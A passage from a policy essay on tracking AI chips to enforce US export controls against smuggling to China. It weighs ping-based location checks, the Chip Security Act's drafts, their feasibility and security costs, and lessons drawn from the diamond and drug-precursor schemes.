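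This result is strong in that it doesn't depend on a single guess about, for example, how many chips smugglers divert. But a simulation varies only the factors its designers included. If its assumptions are too favorable to pings, for instance because they underestimate how often dishonest owners defeat them, running it millions of times does not correct the error.

The costs alone also make the result easy to believe. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a ping-based scheme would cost under $1 million, or about $1 a chip if it covers a million chips. CNAS's mail-in plan would have cost about $2,400 per inspection at 5,000 inspections a year, so $1 million would pay for roughly 400 inspections. The IAPS figure probably leaves out much of the government's cost of following up suspicious replies. But even at ten times the price, pings would check every connected chip many times a year for about $10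 a chip.

The strength of the evidence matters as well as detection per dollar. An inspector who finds an empty rack has evidence for a prosecutor, whereas a late reply to a ping only gives investigators a lead. CSET's *Export Controls*, which summarises the cost study, concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

A hypothetical example shows why a small number of inspections might be enough. Suppose smugglers have diverted 20,000 chips from a registry of 1 million. During a location check, neither the diverted chips nor 50,000 legitimate chips that are switched off, broken or disconnected send a valid reply. Inspectors who draw ten serial numbers from these 70,000 chips have a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one diverted chip. They would need to draw about 150 from the whole registry for a similar chance. The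 diverted chips could not pass the check by replying, because replies from China would arrive too late.

Feldgoise says location checks would generate leads for BIS and make smuggling more expensive, since smugglers would have to spend money to evade them. The added expense could deter some smuggling, but CSET calls the amount "unknowable". Feldgoise also says that pings have serious limitations.

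### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the original bill required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include periodic server check-ins and software that authenticates the chip. Members of Congress have rewritten the bill several times since.

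| Version | What the Commerce Department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | Require a security mechanism that verifies location | Shorter than in later versions |
| House amendment, August 2025 | Require a mechanism that "permits location verification", and require licence holders to report diversions | One year after enactment |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee, March 2026 | Require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a barred country | One year after enactment |
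| House amendment, June 2026 | Begin by assessing possible mechanisms and report to Congress, then require one | Assessment starts on the day of enactment |

The August 2025 text (U.S. House, 2025) applies to each chip before it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, as does the March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes. A chip that a Malaysian reseller sells to another Malaysian company would therefore need a mechanism too. A chip that was already running in Malaysia and was never transferred would seem to fall outside the rule.

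The March version also dropped the requirement that the mechanism permit location verification as such. Instead, the mechanism had to reveal illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. This gives the Commerce Department more freedom to choose a better method later or to accept a poor one.

The department would have to choose among several mechanisms. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals, and calls pings the toughest option. The department would set the rules, and companies would carry out the checks themselves. The June amendment, filed by Huizenga (2026), adds an early study in which the department would identify possible mechanisms, consult the public and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them.

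The bill has not had a separate vote in the full House or Senate. Its sponsors have instead tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Banks's office, reported in July 2026 that the Senate's managers planned to include it along with two other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The Senate Banking Committee's chair did not agree until early December. Until both chambers vote on the same text, any of the differences in the table could still matter.

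### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". There is now strong evidence against the third complaint, that the requirements may be infeasible.

Nvidia has provided most of the technology for location checks. The Decoder relays a Reuters report that Nvidia had built optional software that infers which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Officially, the company sold this as a tool for managing large numbers of chips. Transformer reports that a ping-based check had also worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the hardware they need, so Nvidia would only have to update the firmware, the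 built-in software that runs them.

Congressman Bill Foster says that Nvidia representatives privately called the tracking feasible, and he summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". His account, published in November 2026, would be modest evidence on its own, because he supports the bill and has nothing in writing. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia would be unlikely to impose this requirement on its own customers if it thought the requirement was infeasible.

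The complaint that the technology is untested is fairer. Fleet Intelligence's current users chose to install it, so few of them are likely to be smugglers. Nobody has tested a ping-based scheme on large numbers of owners who want to defeat it. A short trial with a few cooperative data centres and a team paid to evade the checks would answer much of this complaint, and it would fit well in the June amendment's assessment.

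### New points of attack

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a different objection in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). He argues that the act would create an "attack surface", meaning more places for hackers to get in, and that attaching it to the defence bill has inhibited debate.

A tracking system does add risk, because it requires software on the chip that answers outside messages and a central record of where valuable chips are, which a foreign intelligence service would like to read. The size of the risk depends on the system's design and where the chip is used. A chip in a commercial cloud is already connected to the internet, and a check that only times a signed reply doesn't have to read the owner's data or be able to change anything on the chip. Heritage makes this point about privacy. A secure laboratory that keeps its computers off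 the internet would take on more risk by connecting them, but CAIS Action Fund notes that the bill allows on-site audits in such cases.

Nvidia's slogan against such measures is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund replies that the act explicitly forbids them, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here would mean that a chip stops working outside a permitted area. The clause does answer the fear that the act would oblige Nvidia to install a kill switch, but it doesn't ban kill switches, so a later rule or the company itself could still add one.

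Foreign buyers may not care about the distinction. CSIS worries that building enforcement into American chips could reduce trust in them and push customers to other suppliers. This is a real long-term problem, particularly if other governments come to believe that Washington can switch off their data centres. The short-term effect is probably small, because demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply and the alternatives are weaker or also American. Honest buyers would also gain a cheap way to prove that they follow the rules. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries applies to honest companies there too, and reliable location checks would give BIS a reason to relax it.

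### Is it too weak?

FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill and takes a hard line on China, argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on the present scale without location checks. This is hard to dispute, given that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. It is less clear that the bill would close this enforcement gap.

Besides objecting that audits need not be random, Rehman mainly criticizes the March version for being slow. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines after May 2025. The association's March 2026 letter cannot explain the one-year limit, which was already in the August 2025 text, though earlier lobbying may have played a part. If the act becomes law in December 2026, the department would have until December 2027. At the 2025 rate in Epoch AI's central estimate,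 smugglers would bring about 280,000 more chips into China in that time. But Nvidia already has working software, so the department could require it within months.

The choice of mechanism matters more than the date. Under the committee's version, any one of the options is enough, and the department decides which. If it chooses pings, backed by inspectors who make unannounced visits to chips that don't respond, the act would give BIS a way to check a buyer's promise remotely every day, which neither diamond officials nor chemical inspectors have had. If it accepts company attestations, BIS would get another signed promise. CSET did not include written assurances among the five families it assessed, and the June amendment would allow them only for chips that an American company controls. That limit is worth keeping in the final text because the known smugglers had no trouble producing signatures.

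## Which failures should a chip tracking scheme expect?

Location checks would let officials test a buyer's promise after the sale. They would not prevent the older schemes' other failures, most of which have already appeared in the chip trade.

### Genuine papers on the wrong goods

Smugglers of Congolese and Ivorian diamonds obtained real certificates in neighbouring countries. The chip equivalent is a real company that places a real order but lies about its purpose. CSIS reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC silicon in Huawei's main AI processor of 2025. The alleged deception took place at the factory, where a chip registry would otherwise be most reliable. The registry would have recorded the correct number for every chip but listed a front company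 as the first owner.

The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. Morrison Foerster explains that factories must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre processor, and that the rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut this presumption.

Electricity use could reveal a false buyer early. If a data centre has bought enough chips to draw 5 megawatts but its bills six months after delivery show it using only 1, most of the servers are idle, uninstalled or gone. In Indonesia, a sign came later, when officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary and found unused server racks with no processors in them, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang 2026).

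The remedy is to require working chips to send signed replies. CSIS estimates that this would cost under $1 million for a firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers. That is well above the earliest estimates for ping-based checks, but little for an industry that sells processors for $25,000 each.

### Trade moving to the least strict country

When Ghana came under pressure over Ivorian diamonds, the smugglers turned to Guinea and Liberia. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips bound for five more countries, so smugglers may switch to a country the rule doesn't cover. BIS could look for a country whose imports of AI servers grow much faster than the power supply of its data centres, the same kind of comparison that exposed the Republic of Congo.

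Smugglers could also use the exemption for buyers with an American parent company. Prosecutors have already charged owners of American companies with smuggling chips, so a US address is weak evidence that a buyer is honest. BIS would have to check who controls the parent.

Worldwide rules would remove the incentive to move, but the United States has already abandoned one attempt at them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up tiered licensing worldwide. After protests from industry and partner governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it rescinded most of it in November 2026. A less burdensome compromise would require reporting of serial numbers and locations everywhere, but licences only for the riskier destinations.

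### Alerts nobody reads and reports nobody files

Importing authorities never opened about 75,000 notices of precursor shipments, and chip checks would produce far more messages. The Atlantic Council article predicts that BIS will receive millions of data points a day and argues that the agency will need dedicated staff to follow up on suspicious ones.

The number of staff BIS needs depends on whether it handles alerts by chip or by site. Suppose it tracks 1 million chips, and each week one in 1,000 replies late for an innocent reason. At two hours per alert, the work takes 2,000 hours a week, or 50 officials, who cost $15 million a year at $300,000 each. But chips in one building tend to fail together. If the 1,000 alerts come from 60 sites and officials spend two hours on each site, three officials can do the work for $900,000 a year. A growing backlog, or a growing share of cases that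 officials close without contacting the owner, would show that the system was failing.

Officials can also be slow to act on an alert. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce spotted suspicious activity and opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, but asked Nvidia for sales records only in May 2025, at least four months later. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Commerce agents' work stopped suddenly late in 2025. According to that report, Nvidia's general counsel had emailed the agents about the case, citing permission from one of their superiors, and officials moved it to the Justice Department to protect it from any appearance of influence. The two departments instead say the transfer followed an on-site check in June 2025, and they complain of inaccurate reporting.

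One remedy is an automatic hold on new shipments while an inquiry is open. At 5 per cent annual interest, a month's delay on an order of 5,000 chips worth $125 million would cost an honest buyer about $520,000, plus any lost business. A hold should therefore expire unless officials give reasons for renewing it.

Missing reports are harder to deal with, because in chips the companies that know most have reasons to stay quiet.

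### Inspections announced in advance

A Kimberley Process review mission needs the host country's consent and agreed terms, so the host always has time to prepare. BIS officers also need local permission to work abroad. In June 2025 they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police or other law enforcement officials. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, so Megaspeed may have had a warning even if nobody announced the visit. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the buyer had time to set up replicas.

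BIS could test for this by comparing the results of announced and surprise visits. If buyers nearly always pass announced visits and often fail surprise ones, announced visits are of little use. Another sign would be chips that start responding to location checks a day or two before inspectors arrive.

The remedy is a standing agreement with each partner government that lets inspectors choose which serial numbers to check when they arrive. Ten more officers would cost about $3 million a year at the rate above. If each made two visits a week, they could make about 1,000 visits a year, at about $3,000 per visit. Partner governments would also have to accept foreign officers at short notice, which may be harder to secure than the funding.

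### Buyers switching to what is not listed

Drug makers answered each new listing with a designer precursor, and Nvidia did something similar, openly and lawfully. The October 2022 controls applied to chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed and scored chips on total processing performance, adjusted for their area. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it also required notice before exports of some chips just below the limit.

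Nvidia's H20 scored about 2,370 points, just below the 2,400 at which the notice requirement began for a chip of its design. It stayed outside the rules until April 2025, 17 months after the new limits took effect.

A designer precursor yields the same drug as the chemical it replaces, but a weaker chip is a poorer substitute for a restricted one. Tang and Tran estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, so a buyer needs many more H20s for the same training job. A new product that scores a few per cent under a limit is a warning sign. BIS could require designers to submit such products for review before selling them to China. Reviewing a handful of designs a year would cost BIS little, but it would delay some harmless sales.

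Chinese-made chips are the substitute that American controls cannot reach directly. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites data from the market researcher IDC on data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) adds that Chinese suppliers together hold more than half the market.

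These shares say little about how much computing power China can make for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, the gap in computing power is much wider:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 H100-equivalents = 3.8 per cent

The main limit on Huawei's AI chip output is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. In Epoch AI's breakdown, 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory, together 34 per cent of the total. High-bandwidth memory is in effect a precursor of the AI chip, and a scheme that tracks only finished processors would miss it. Since only a few firms make it, they could report every sale and buyer to a small team of officials. A rise in Huawei's output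 beyond what Chinese memory plants can support would point to smuggling.

Renting is the third substitute. The November 2026 rule adds up a customer's use across a provider's linked data centres, so a provider cannot split one customer among them, but a customer can still split its work among several providers. The sign of this would be a group of new customers just below the limit, with the same payment details or working hours. Tang and Tran warn that providers would probably have to compare accounts to find such groups, including those of researchers and start-ups who have done nothing wrong.

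The control on renting is also the most expensive of these remedies. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule. Some of the delayed deals may still go ahead, so the permanent loss is probably smaller.

### Rules that lag behind the technology

China controlled three fentanyl precursors nearly two years after the UN did. American chip rules have also lagged, partly because old rules stayed in place. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not repeal it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that this made it unclear whether the 2023 licence requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that it did. According to Quartz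 (2026), the practical question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy advanced processors through their operations in countries like Malaysia.

Fixed numbers also go out of date. The remote-access limit of 12 million points equals about 760 H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Nvidia chip of 2026 has the power of 3.9 H100s, so the same limit covers only

760 ÷ 3.9 = 195 chips

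or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. As chips improve, the limit will catch more ordinary customers. Better training methods work in the opposite direction, because they let a customer do more without reaching the limit. BIS would need to review the number at least once a year. It is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and a fixed date for the next review would be a cheap addition. Companies would pay for it in uncertainty, since a data centre takes longer to build than a year.

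### Who gains from an honest scheme?

The comparison with diamonds and chemicals is weakest on incentives. Diamond companies feared that buyers would come to associate all their stones with war, so they helped build the Kimberley Process. Nearly all states wanted fewer illegal drugs, so they joined the drug convention. Chip makers, by contrast, lose sales under export controls, and the government of the main destination opposes the controls.

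Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2026 that the company had held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). By IDC's count, its share had fallen to 34 per cent. Few people who use an AI model ask where its processors came from, so Nvidia also has little of the diamond trade's fear of losing shoppers.

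A chip tracking scheme should not depend on a seller to volunteer doubts about a customer worth billions of dollars. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records, though the timing does not prove that the request caused the decision.

A scandal can change a company's incentives, though. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return* (Barua, 2026) describes the oversight committee that the board set up amid the Megaspeed investigation. By the end of the month, with its reputation at risk, Nvidia had announced its tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies.

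The law should therefore require companies to report, with lighter penalties for those that report early. The Atlantic Council article suggests that a third party could monitor the arrangement alongside BIS and a chip company. It could compare Nvidia's records with customs data without leaving the decision to Nvidia. Companies would have to trust the monitor with commercial secrets, but they should not be the ones to choose it.

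China's opposition is harder to get around. Exporters of diamonds and precursors can expect a reply from an authority in the importing country, at least in principle. No Chinese authority has a reason to send one for a smuggled chip. Beijing may not allow checks on licensed chips either. According to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that the H20 could reveal a user's location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. If Beijing forbids Chinese companies to answer location checks on the H200s they buy, American officials will know which chips went to China but not which company is using them.

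### What partner countries will accept

With China unwilling to help, the scheme depends on countries along the route. Malaysia has the most at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that on 18 November the trade minister said the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially told it of the new requirements. Malaysian customs officers were also checking whether chips had been re-exported.

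Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia would let Washington restrict where American companies send the chips they make there, but would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The statement concerned manufacturing, not location checks, but it suggests that Malaysia will help enforce American rules on American goods and resist a wider effort to exclude Chinese business.

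Other governments in the region have also been more willing to pursue smugglers than to endorse the policy. Ang quotes Singapore's statement that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said it did not want to become a transit hub for American goods going to China. Indonesia's raid followed a request from the FBI. These commitments are useful because a false customs declaration breaks a country's own law, whatever its government thinks of American policy.

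CSIS lists the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong as key diversion hubs, and the November 2026 rule restored a licence requirement for an older group of countries that includes the UAE. The UAE has also been a hub for diamonds with doubtful declared values and a large exporter of propanol and isopropanol to Syria. That record is a reason to ask for surprise inspections there from the start, though it does not show that Emirati officials would ignore chip smuggling.

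Partner countries would probably cooperate more in return for a concrete benefit than out of shared concern for American security aims. CSIS proposes simpler export conditions for companies that voluntarily accept verification, and the same bargain could work for governments. A country that answered notices promptly and admitted inspectors could get licences faster, and BIS could withdraw that benefit if it stopped replying.

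### A scheme run by one government

The United States can move much faster than the Kimberley Process, in which one member can block a decision. BIS's remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day BIS published it.

The US government can also reverse its export rules quickly. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. After about six weeks in force, the rule was suspended from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Washington also restricted the H20 and then licensed it again within four months. Companies that expect a rule to disappear have less reason to pay for compliance, and a partner government that has angered local investors by enforcing it may have to explain why it did so.

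Policy also depends on who writes it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the remote-access rule, which BIS enforces. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies need a consistent position from Washington, and that controls run by one government last only as long as that government wants them. It recommends controls shared with allies, covering training, access to models and cloud customers. Shared controls would be harder to abandon, but the Kimberley Process shows the risk of requiring everyone's agreement for every change. A small group of chip-making countries that decides by majority might avoid both problems.

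### Is tracking worth its cost?

An imperfect scheme can still serve its supporters' aims of delaying China's progress and making smuggling expensive, and Epoch AI's figures help their case. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled over 2024 and 2025. That averages 330,000 a year, more than a third of what it expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so China cannot easily replace the processors that smugglers fail to deliver.

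On this view, tracking is cheap. At the top of the CSIS range, location checks would cost about $13.5 million in the first year. Suppose they kept out only a tenth of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. The cost would be

$13,500,000 ÷ 28,000 = $482 per chip

for goods that sell for $25,000 or more. Staff to follow up the alerts would add to this, but not enough to change the answer.

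Opponents point to other harms. CSIS compares tracking with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan to put encryption with government-held keys into consumer devices, which damaged trust in US technology and gave foreign rivals a selling point. It adds that Beijing has used earlier controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Tang and Tran similarly argue that each new layer of monitoring may shorten the time American companies have influence over China's AI industry.

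Chatham House doubts that the controls can achieve their aim, because developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. But CSIS reports that DeepSeek relied on smuggled hardware and on chips it bought before the ban, which weakens the example. Better algorithms also make every processor more useful, including those that tracking would keep out.

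The claim that controls speed up China's development of its own chips is stronger. Nvidia's fall from 95 to 34 per cent of the market coincided with the controls, and Huawei gained customers it might never have won otherwise. But this is mainly an objection to the ban on sales. Tracking adds to the effect only as far as it helps enforce the ban, because smuggled Nvidia chips reduce demand for Huawei's.

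Extra demand cannot raise Huawei's output much in the next few years, since memory is the bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Most of the harm from pushing China towards self-sufficiency would come after 2030, when Huawei plans its first AI chips with stacked processor layers. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will matter most should therefore be more willing to accept that harm than someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

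US export licences could affect China's computing power more than smuggling or tracking. The H200s that China could lawfully buy would have more computing power than everything Huawei is expected to make in 2026. If Beijing stopped limiting those purchases, tracking would do little to reduce China's total and would be useful mainly for checking who was using the chips.
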